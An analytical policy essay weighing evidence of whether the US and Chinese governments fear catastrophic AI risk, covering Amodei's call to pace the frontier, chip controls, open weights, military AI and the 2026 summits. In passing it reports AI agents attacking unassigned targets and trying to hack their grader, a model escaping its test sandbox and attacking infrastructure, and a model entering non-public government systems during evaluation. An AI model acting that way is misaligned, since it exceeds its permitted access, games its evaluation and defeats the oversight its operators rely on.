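In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry to improve its models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

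He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of other companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because it is legally difficult.
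3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist had called for voluntary slowdowns a week earlier.

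Trump rejected the idea within two days. On 13 September he said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). The next day, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Yet in the same series of posts he claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which is hard to reconcile with calling the danger a hoax.

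Trump had political reasons to react this way. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu 2026) argues that Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement and the warnings as an attempt to deny him a place in history. His adviser David Sacks had already blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". These motives make the posts a poorer guide to what Trump privately believes. But he chose to deny the danger when he could have turned the companies down by citing China alone.

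China's foreign ministry also responded on 14 September. Asked about Amodei's essay, its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The essay had also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and asked Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Guo did not deny that the risk was real. The state-run *Global Times* was harsher and called the essay a "Cold War playbook", as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports. Before the essay appeared, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster had already warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China, according to Thorbecke.

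Any Chinese government would probably have objected to a plan designed to keep China behind, whether or not it feared a catastrophe. Guo's remark therefore barely changes the odds that Beijing is worried, while Trump's posts make it somewhat less likely that Washington is. But neither government replied by offering to slow some part of its own programme if the other did the same, though each could have.

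The companies had interests of their own. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown can benefit the leader. Trump suspected the reverse, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Since then the companies have delayed some training, though no law required them to. OpenAI said in November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, according to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Also in November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

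### Official targets for speed

In August 2025 China's State Council published targets for how widely people use AI, as part of its AI Plus campaign. It wanted the use of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The same document has a short passage on safety, which mentions opaque models, false answers and discrimination by algorithms. The document does not mention weapons or loss of control.

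The United States has no such target for its whole economy, but Trump has tried to remove obstacles to AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to remove barriers to using AI, though it kept minimum safeguards for uses with a high impact on people's rights or safety. That summer the government's purchasing agency arranged for federal departments to get leading chatbots for a dollar or less. In July Trump ordered faster permits for large data centres, including those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power.

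These policies affect different risks. A hospital that adopts an existing model does not make the next model more dangerous, so widespread adoption is compatible with caution about frontier models. Data centres supply the computing power for training those models, which makes the American measures more relevant to the dangers Amodei described. The Chinese targets are more relevant to the risks from agents. The State Council wants agents to be in use almost everywhere by 2030, and TC260 has warned that agents might attack networks on their own initiative.

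Neither set of policies is good evidence of indifference, since a worried government would still want growth and better public services. But neither government made the faster permits or the adoption targets conditional on safety tests for the most capable systems, as a worried government might have done.

### Open model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them or stop users from removing the safeguards. A government worried about terrorists or hackers would therefore have a strong reason to restrict the release of the most capable open models.

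Both governments have encouraged open models. Trump's AI Action Plan supported them, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States needed more of them to counter China. Xi endorsed them in Shanghai in July. The choice is more pressing for China because its leading companies publish their models' weights, while most of the strongest American models are closed.

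Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reasons that Beijing could stop any open-weight release by legal or other means. Beijing allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable. Open models also bring considerable benefits. They have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, and they help start-ups attract investment and talent. They also ease the chip shortage, because companies with few chips struggle to serve customers and train new models at the same time.

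Webster doubts that political fears will change the policy, because the best models need expensive hardware and a dissident would have to use closely monitored networks to reach a large audience in China. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change it. When he wrote in August, American and British government testers had recently rated leading Chinese models well behind the frontier in offensive cyber abilities. Shen (2026) reported in July, in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, that analysts quoted by the *South China Morning Post* already expected the policy to change.

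The reassurance about cyber abilities may not last. In December 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax announced M4, a model that had broken published encryption schemes that no one had previously reported breaking. In tests it had also escaped from its closed environment and attacked the company's infrastructure, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). MiniMax restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version and said it would offer them only to a limited set of domestic research institutions.

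DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December that sets conditions for releasing weights. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists the four risks it covers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Liu explains how the policy works. DeepSeek will test each model without the safeguards that protect its online service, because those do not travel with the weights. It will then place the model in one of three levels for each risk:

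- A model weaker than the best open model can go out after passing its safety assessment.
- A model at least as strong as the best open model, but short of the frontier, needs further analysis and the approval of an ethics committee.
- A model at or beyond the frontier also needs that approval, and the tests must show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and DeepSeek's red lines.

This test is stricter than any the Chinese state applies to open weights. But DeepSeek wrote the policy and appoints the committee, and Liu doubts that companies will always keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. Chinese officials may have encouraged DeepSeek or MiniMax in private, but neither the Chinese nor the American government is publicly known to have blocked the release of an open model because it might cause a catastrophe.

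### Chips

American controls on advanced chips are costly, and people often cite them as a sign that Washington takes AI seriously. The Biden administration introduced the main controls in October 2022 to keep China from using the chips for military modernisation, including work on weapons of mass destruction. In 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, took a $4.5 billion charge after the Trump administration required licences for the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market.

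The controls clearly show that American officials fear China, but they are weak evidence of whether officials fear the technology itself. The US government has limited the computing power that Chinese companies can buy while helping American companies get more. Officials who thought rogue AI was the greatest danger would have to worry about American laboratories too, particularly since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American.

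Trump's decision on the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, supports the same conclusion. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. An official who thought that more computing power in China might cause a catastrophe would be unlikely to accept a share of the revenue as compensation. The deal makes sense for a government weighing sales against its lead over China. The administration tightened its chip controls in November 2026, but American companies remained free to train models as large as they could afford.

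Some people support the controls because they fear the technology. Drexel and Kelley have argued that a China with fewer chips is less likely to cause an AI disaster, and Amodei wants to preserve the American lead partly to leave room to slow down. A worried administration might therefore keep the controls. But an unworried one that wanted to beat China would be about as likely to keep them, so keeping them is weak evidence of concern.

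China has also accepted less computing power for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. In September 2025 the CAC told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, the *Financial Times* reported. That probably slowed some Chinese developers for a while. The obvious motives were to reduce dependence on an American supplier and create demand for Chinese chips, so the instruction should not count as caution about AI.

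### Military AI

Both countries' armed forces are building weapons that can operate with less human involvement. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not ban autonomous weapons. Under Biden the Pentagon began a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones. It is now setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November 2026 reported by the trade publication DefenseScoop.

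Since at least 2019, China's military planners have expected war to become "intelligentised", with AI used throughout weapons, planning and command. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the army displayed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles. The army publishes much less about its programmes than the Pentagon does, which is partly why the American record looks fuller.

The Pentagon has also resisted a limit proposed by a supplier. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon responded by trying to label the company a security risk. Officials argued that the government, not a contractor, should decide which lawful uses to allow. That is a serious argument, and accepting it doesn't imply carelessness about AI. However, the government did not adopt the limit on autonomous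 weapons as its own policy, though it could have.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The news site The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement. The conference works by consensus, so neither the United States nor China blocked the decision.

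China sounds more willing to ban such weapons, but its definition is so narrow that it would give up almost nothing under a ban. Its 2018 position paper defined them as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features. Two of them, the lack of an off switch and the unpredictable learning, describe a loss of control, so Chinese diplomats were thinking about that risk years before chatbots became popular.

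Reuters reported that neither country signed a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain in February 2026. The understanding on military decisions that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen that November left both countries' programmes in place. On military AI, neither government has given up anything it is known to want. However, an army that expects its enemy to have autonomous weapons will want them even if its commanders distrust the technology, so military programmes are poor evidence of whether a government is worried.

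### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The US and Chinese governments did not sign. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

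Signing would have been easy for either government, but their refusal is probably not good evidence of how seriously they take catastrophic risk. Most governments did not sign, including many that had signed stronger statements at earlier summits. Trump's officials object to international control of AI on principle. China prefers rules made at the United Nations or in the organisation it wants to host in Shanghai. Both objections would apply whatever the two governments thought about rogue AI or engineered pathogens.

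### American restrictions that did have a cost

The best evidence of American caution dates from June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone, days after launching them. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that officials were worried because researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to find software flaws and potentially exploit them. On 30 June Anthropic made Fable 5 widely available again, but it restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations that the government had approved.

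Two possible explanations for the order have nothing to do with catastrophe. One is that it was partly a punishment, since the administration was on bad terms with Anthropic. That looks less likely because on 26 June OpenAI said it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers at the administration's request. The other is that officials feared foreign intelligence services. This fits an order aimed at foreign nationals, but it fits the later limits less well, because they kept Mythos 5 from most Americans too. Officials seem to have feared what the model could do in almost anyone's hands.

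A costly restriction is still weaker evidence of concern about catastrophic risk if fear of foreign spies could also explain it. On the same illustrative figures as before, the restriction has a likelihood ratio of ten and raises an observer's estimate that the government is worried from 50 to 91 per cent. But an unworried government that feared spies might impose it one time in ten instead of one in fifty, which would lower the ratio to two and the estimate to 67 per cent.

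Officials may have acted secretly in other cases. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or give the reasons. If he is right, the government has more practical influence over releases than its voluntary framework suggests, and the public evidence understates how cautious it is.

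VandeHei's main subject is encryption, which protects things such as online banking and private messages. At least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break it. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei writes that the administration asked them to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. *The New York Times* had reported a similar request by the NSA to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the agency has since disputed such reports.

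If the government did ask American companies to stop work in which they were ahead, that was a real act of restraint. A general failure of encryption could do enormous damage to banks and public services, so concern about it comes close to concern about catastrophic misuse. But the request also has a good explanation that doesn't require such concern. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the research and use it to break American codes. The NSA breaks codes itself, so it would want to limit who knows the methods even if it expected no disaster. The reported request also covered only one line of research, so it would not have slowed the general progress that worried Amodei.

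Trump's officials have been more cautious about cyberattacks than his posts about hoaxes suggest. They were willing to interrupt the business of two leading companies when they saw a specific, demonstrated danger, but they have not been as willing to act on the risk of losing control of AI, even after the attack on Hugging Face.

### The nearest Chinese equivalent

In June and early July 2026, Chinese officials discussed restrictions that might have been equally expensive. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), the commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models. The limits might have covered open models and unreleased ones. Chinese companies would have lost some of the foreign users they had won since 2025.

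The officials' other proposals suggest that they mainly wanted to protect a national asset. They discussed making the theft or leaking of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. Sources also told Reuters that Chinese authorities were deeply worried about one form of misuse, that Washington might use Mythos against China. When Reuters published its report, it was unclear whether any limits would take effect.

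A proposal by Chinese legal experts comes closer to a safety measure. At a roundtable in May, summarised in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, they suggested a simple filing for basic open-source tools and security reviews for more advanced ones. The proposal would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restrict them to domestic use. If Beijing adopted this for models that could help people make pathogens or attack infrastructure, it would give up some of the influence abroad that its open models have brought. That would be at least as strong evidence of concern as the American restrictions of June.

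Two facts partly excuse China's shorter list of cautious acts that required a sacrifice. American companies were the first to build models with such strong cyber abilities, so Washington had to decide what to do about them earlier. Chinese officials can also instruct a company privately, with less chance that a journalist will find out. The first excuse became weaker when MiniMax announced M4, a Chinese model that can break published encryption schemes and escape from a test environment. MiniMax itself set all the publicly known limits on M4.

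## What do the 2026 US-China agreements on AI show?

The 2026 agreements show that both governments think a serious AI incident is likely enough to prepare for. They show much less about how worried either government is, because neither gave up anything important to reach them. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and discussed AI each time. Only American officials have reported the two most striking promises, "minimum guardrails" for AI and human involvement in major military decisions. China's account of the same meeting does not include them.

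Summits are useful for comparing the two governments because both describe the same event. When both publish a promise, each has publicly accepted it at home. When only one does, the promise is mainly evidence of what that government wanted people to hear.

### From Beijing to Washington

The plan for talks predates Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May. A commentary from Fudan University cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of 6 May that the two governments were considering an official AI dialogue led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. During the visit, Bessent told CNBC that they would establish a "protocol", mainly to prevent non-state actors from getting AI models (Malay Mail, 2026). This was a concern about misuse, which would include catastrophic misuse if the models were capable enough.

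China's foreign ministry was vaguer. Asked by a reporter on 19 May, spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI between the two governments. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he calls the countries "two leading AI powers" that need to promote AI's development and improve its governance. The report contains nothing about a protocol or non-state actors.

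Some Chinese experts shared Bessent's worry. On 12 May Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University listed the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors among the most pressing AI risks, according to *AI Safety in China*. But Sun Chenghao, of the same Tsinghua centre, expected the talks to be broader than those in Geneva in 2024 and perhaps to cover youth employment, so much of the discussion of AI's "risks" could be about jobs.

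In September, officials prepared the next agreement during trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September. Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is almost entirely about trade and mentions AI only in its last sentence. But Bessent seems to have given AI more attention than that, since *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he concentrated on creating a channel for AI incidents.

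Xi's state visit to Washington began three days later. On 24 September he told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI".

### The September texts side by side

The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its list of results the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passage from each, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list in full.

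| Subject | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
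| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No such item |

The passages match so closely that officials must have negotiated the wording. Both governments therefore publicly accepted that AI carries risks and that incidents involving it may need urgent communication between them. But the agreed text fails the second of the five tests because it names no specific danger. "Risks and benefits" could refer to anything from engineered pathogens to lost jobs. Neither version includes Xi's phrase about malicious use, which would have been slightly more specific.

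The disagreement over the name is mainly a reason to be cautious about American accounts of these meetings. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to adopt Trump's term, "super intelligence", as the White House said. But Chinese officials kept writing "AI", and China's state news agency used "super intelligence" in its account of the November summit only when reporting what Trump said. Either Xi agreed to the name out of politeness and his officials ignored it, or the White House treated a polite response as an agreement. Trump and Bessent may have done something similar with Xi's remarks in Shenzhen.

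AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list, after cooperation against narcotics and before the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta. The order does not necessarily reflect importance, since Iran is third and the Second World War is fourth. According to a separate paragraph, the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Neither government has explained whether a military AI incident would go through that arrangement or the new AI channel.

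### What counts as an incident?

Bessent described the channel on 10 November as a direct way for each government to alert the other to serious incidents. He also hoped the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that three basic matters were still open:

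- Neither government had said what makes an incident serious enough to report.
- Neither had named the officials or agency that would send and receive alerts.
- Neither had said what the government receiving an alert should do next.

Recent incidents show why the first of these matters. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. Because the model was American and the victim was Australian, it is unclear whether Washington would have to alert Beijing to a similar case today. When MiniMax's M4 model escaped its test environment, it seems to have affected no foreign computer, but many researchers would consider such an escape a more important warning than an ordinary data breach.

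The missing definitions also make it harder to tell which danger the governments have in mind. Christopher LaRoche argues in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes that without shared criteria, one country might mistake a technical failure for an attack. Xiao had made the same point in May. A government could want the channel to prevent such a mistake even if it thought AI accidents would do little damage by themselves. An accident that set off a war would still be a catastrophe, but this worry is closer to the old fear of accidental war than to the fear that people will permanently lose control of AI.

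### Did the November dialogue take place?

It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November happened. As of 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific summit opened in Shenzhen, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. The Chinese state news agency's report on Shenzhen does not mention a session of the dialogue. The Reuters report of Bessent's television remarks the following day does not mention one either, although he was listing the trip's achievements.

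The September wording allows several explanations. "By November" would let the White House count an earlier meeting, while "in November" would not. Neither text specifies who must take part, so both governments could also count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. Officials may also have met without announcing it. Despite its title, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports only Bessent's speech of 10 November and is not evidence of a session.

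If specialists met, they have published no result that would help an outsider judge either government's concern. A missed deadline would be weak evidence that a government is unconcerned, since officials often miss deadlines on matters they care about.

### The Shenzhen accounts

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November. Trump and Bessent gave the American account of the meeting in television interviews. The Chinese account is a state news agency report, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026).

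| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Trump: both leaders favour "at least minimum guardrails" | Absent |
| Military decisions | Bessent: both agreed that humans should always be involved | Absent |
| Human control of AI in general | Only in Bessent's speech before the summit | Xi: both countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |
| Cooperation | Trump: a "strong interest" on both sides | Trump: more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence" |

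Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have minimum guardrails, but admitted that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This was a small change from September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In a speech the same day, he opposed global rules that might stifle AI, though he acknowledged that the technology's harmful elements needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism the leaders agreed on.

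The military understanding would be more important if both governments had confirmed it. Bessent announced it on CNBC on 20 November and called it very important, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he described it in three ways that would have quite different effects:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Read literally, this would rule out a drone that selects and attacks its own targets.
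- AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". This would allow such a drone in a minor action.
- No major operation "should be launched without a human being involved". This would allow autonomous weapons even in a major operation, provided that a person had ordered it.

The third version would hardly restrict either army, since no general is likely to let software start a war. Bessent was speaking off the cuff, so it would be unfair to read his words as if they were treaty text. But no published text shows which version Xi accepted, or whether he accepted any of them.

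China's account of the meeting does not confirm the understanding. The closest statement in it is Xi's line about human control, but he has used similar words since 2023 without mentioning weapons. Bessent may have been describing a private agreement that Chinese officials preferred not to publish, or he may have applied Xi's general phrase to the armed forces. The White House's claim about the name "super intelligence" makes the second explanation at least plausible. The 2024 promise about nuclear weapons covers much less, but it remains the better evidence because both governments included it in their own official summaries.

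On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces. They reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but did not mention AI. The declaration would have been a natural place to repeat the 2024 promise, although Russia was not a party to that promise and may have been the reason they left it out.

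### Who asked for what, and what it cost them

American officials made the more specific requests. Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, create the incident channel, and exchange methods for testing models before release. China's public summary of the September agreement did not list testing. In September Xi asked for joint action against misuse, and in November he asked for human control. He named loss of control more clearly than the Americans did, but he did not ask for any specific step that officials could carry out.

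Finance and trade officials led the talks on both sides, whereas diplomats and technology officials had led the 2024 talks in Geneva, according to Geopolitechs. A vice-premier and a treasury secretary have far more authority than the department heads who went to Geneva, and Bessent said he was acting on Trump's instructions. But they have less expertise in AI, and they were also responsible for tariffs and farm exports. A government that wanted to discuss how a model might help someone make a pathogen would normally send people who test models. Neither government published a full list of its delegation, so such people may have attended. The public evidence suggests that both leaders wanted an AI agreement from the summit, but not that either had an urgent technical question to resolve.

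Neither government made a large concession. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so the talks did not make it less willing to compete. Beijing did not offer to show foreigners its tests or agree to restrict its open models. The two governments did not even have to compromise on a name for the dialogue, because each used its own.

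Honestly reporting a dangerous failure in a domestic model through the incident channel would embarrass the company that built it, reveal what the model could do and perhaps help a rival copy it. A government would be much more likely to accept these consequences if it were worried about catastrophic risk. Agreeing to set up the channel doesn't require a government to accept any of them, particularly when nobody has defined which failures to report.

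### Shared worry or inexpensive diplomacy?

Those who see shared worry in the agreements can point out that AI kept returning to the agenda. The leaders could have spent three summits on tariffs, Iran and Taiwan, but they chose to discuss AI's risks too. They promised talks in May, and in September they agreed to a named dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Setting up the channel suggests that both governments think incidents could happen. Bessent's concern about non-state actors also overlaps with Xi's about malicious use, and both men spoke of keeping humans in command.

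The agreements are also what one would expect from two leaders who wanted a successful summit and were not especially worried about AI. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) describes the Washington visit as "marked more by pomp than substance". Renshaw and Hunnicutt of Reuters wrote in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that Trump's November trip produced "few tangible victories". A dialogue on AI gives leaders something to announce when harder disputes remain unsettled. It also has diplomatic value. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) welcomed the new working groups because they might keep disputes from escalating. China also gained recognition as America's equal in AI. Guo's phrase about two leading powers suggests that Beijing noticed this, and after the September summit it called the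 dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

The second reading explains more of the details, especially the missing definitions. Officials who expected to need the channel soon would probably have decided who answers it. But two months is a short time in diplomacy, and the governments may have been working on the details in private.

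The same text is slightly better evidence of concern in Washington than in Beijing. China's approved language already called for dialogue and human control, so signing was easy for Xi. Trump had dismissed the danger as a hoax at the United Nations three days before the White House announced a dialogue on AI risks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a worried government would sign such a text 95 times in 100. If an unworried Chinese government would sign it 80 times in 100, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, and an observer who began at even odds would become 54 per cent confident that Beijing was worried. If an unworried Trump administration would sign it only 60 times in 100, the ratio is about 1.6, and the observer would become 61 per cent confident that Washington was worried. That difference may still be too large, because Trump wanted a successful visit and could present the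 dialogue as his own achievement.

The American evidence also partly reflects fear of China. When Bessent announced the military understanding in an interview, he said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This is a real concern about misuse, but it is about the misuse of Chinese models rather than American ones.

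## Do the usual doubts about China apply equally to the United States?

Most of the usual doubts about China's concern also apply to the United States, but some are stronger for one country than the other. Two are stronger for China: its top leaders name catastrophic dangers mainly to foreigners, and its officials often use the word for "safety" to mean the security of the Party. Doubts about policy reversals and company influence are stronger for the United States. If a doubt applies equally to both countries, that is a reason to trust Washington less, but it does not make Beijing more trustworthy.

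### Are the statements meant for foreigners?

Singer and colleagues suspected that the Party backed CnAISDA largely to gain a role in global AI discussions. Lim (2026) similarly writes in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal role when countries set AI standards. A government with that aim would talk abroad about AI's dangers whether or not it was worried about them.

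The October 2026 edition of MIRI's memo gives this suspicion some support. Eight of its thirteen entries record statements or signatures by Chinese state bodies, and seven of those eight come from international settings. The exception is the passage on self-improving AI from TC260's Framework 3.0, which MIRI added to the memo after July.

The November warning in *Qiushi* is harder for sceptics to explain, because it was for domestic readers. The author, Qing Yuan, wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people don't expect and even threaten human survival. The warning takes up one sentence of a long article on global governance, after others on deepfakes, attacks on city water and power systems, and military AI. Qing uses them all to argue that no country can manage the risks alone, and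 accuses unnamed countries of using national security as a pretext for export controls. As jacquesthibs points out, the article does not call for slowing down. But Qing could have argued for international cooperation with deepfakes and power cuts alone, so the sentence about survival is still evidence of concern. In January, the *People's Daily* had also published a conversation between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi on why the world is paying attention to superintelligence.

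American officials also speak to foreign audiences. According to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans*, both governments wrote their 2025 plans for the same global audience. A week before a summit with Xi, Bessent spoke about keeping human judgment in command. American officials may also want safety talks for reasons other than safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former US officials value such talks for what they reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

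On misuse, however, Trump and his advisers gave their clearest warnings in instructions to American agencies, such as the June 2026 order on cyber testing. There is therefore less reason to suspect that these warnings were meant for foreign audiences than there is with Beijing's. But Trump had a domestic reason to sound less worried than he was when he made his remarks about a "hoax", because many voters and investors had a stake in the AI boom.

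### Does "safety" mean the security of the regime?

Alex Colville, who researches Chinese media, thinks Western analysts have been too quick to see agreement between China and the West. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), he compares the safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 with the national standard for approving chatbots. Ten of the 17 had contributed to the standard, so he takes it as a guide to what they meant by "safety". In a set of sample test questions for the standard, support for human rights can count as a threat to state power, and academic research can count as terrorism or extremism.

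Colville then asked three chatbots approved in China to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's recommended none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's recommended some, along with government initiatives. One question to three chatbots is only an illustration, but the answers fit the written rules.

Others share his suspicion. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) notes that threats to the political regime were among the six risks in Chen Yixin's essay.

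This evidence is convincing about what Chinese chatbots are allowed to say, but less so about whether officials fear a catastrophe, since a government can censor chatbots and also fear rogue AI. The desire to censor may even strengthen the fear. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that officials obsessed with control have little reason to let autonomous machines operate unchecked if that threatens the Party's hold on power. An expert interviewed by China Media Project around the time of the 2024 Third Plenum thought the leadership had already stopped seeing AI mainly as a public opinion problem that it could leave to the CAC.

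American officials also bring politics into AI safety. The White House recommended in its Action Plan that federal agencies buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias". Bessent tied AI safety to American leadership, writing on social media that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

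China's political rules control more than the American ones do. An American company that ignores the purchasing rule loses government customers but can still sell to everyone else, while a Chinese company that fails the CAC's content tests can't offer its chatbot to the public. The doubt therefore applies more strongly to China, mainly as a reason to interpret the word *anquan* carefully.

### How high does catastrophic risk rank?

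Singer and colleagues concluded in AI Frontiers that frontier safety was a secondary priority in China's domestic policy and diplomacy, behind AI development and economic growth. CAICT's ranking of loss of control below data leaks supports their conclusion.

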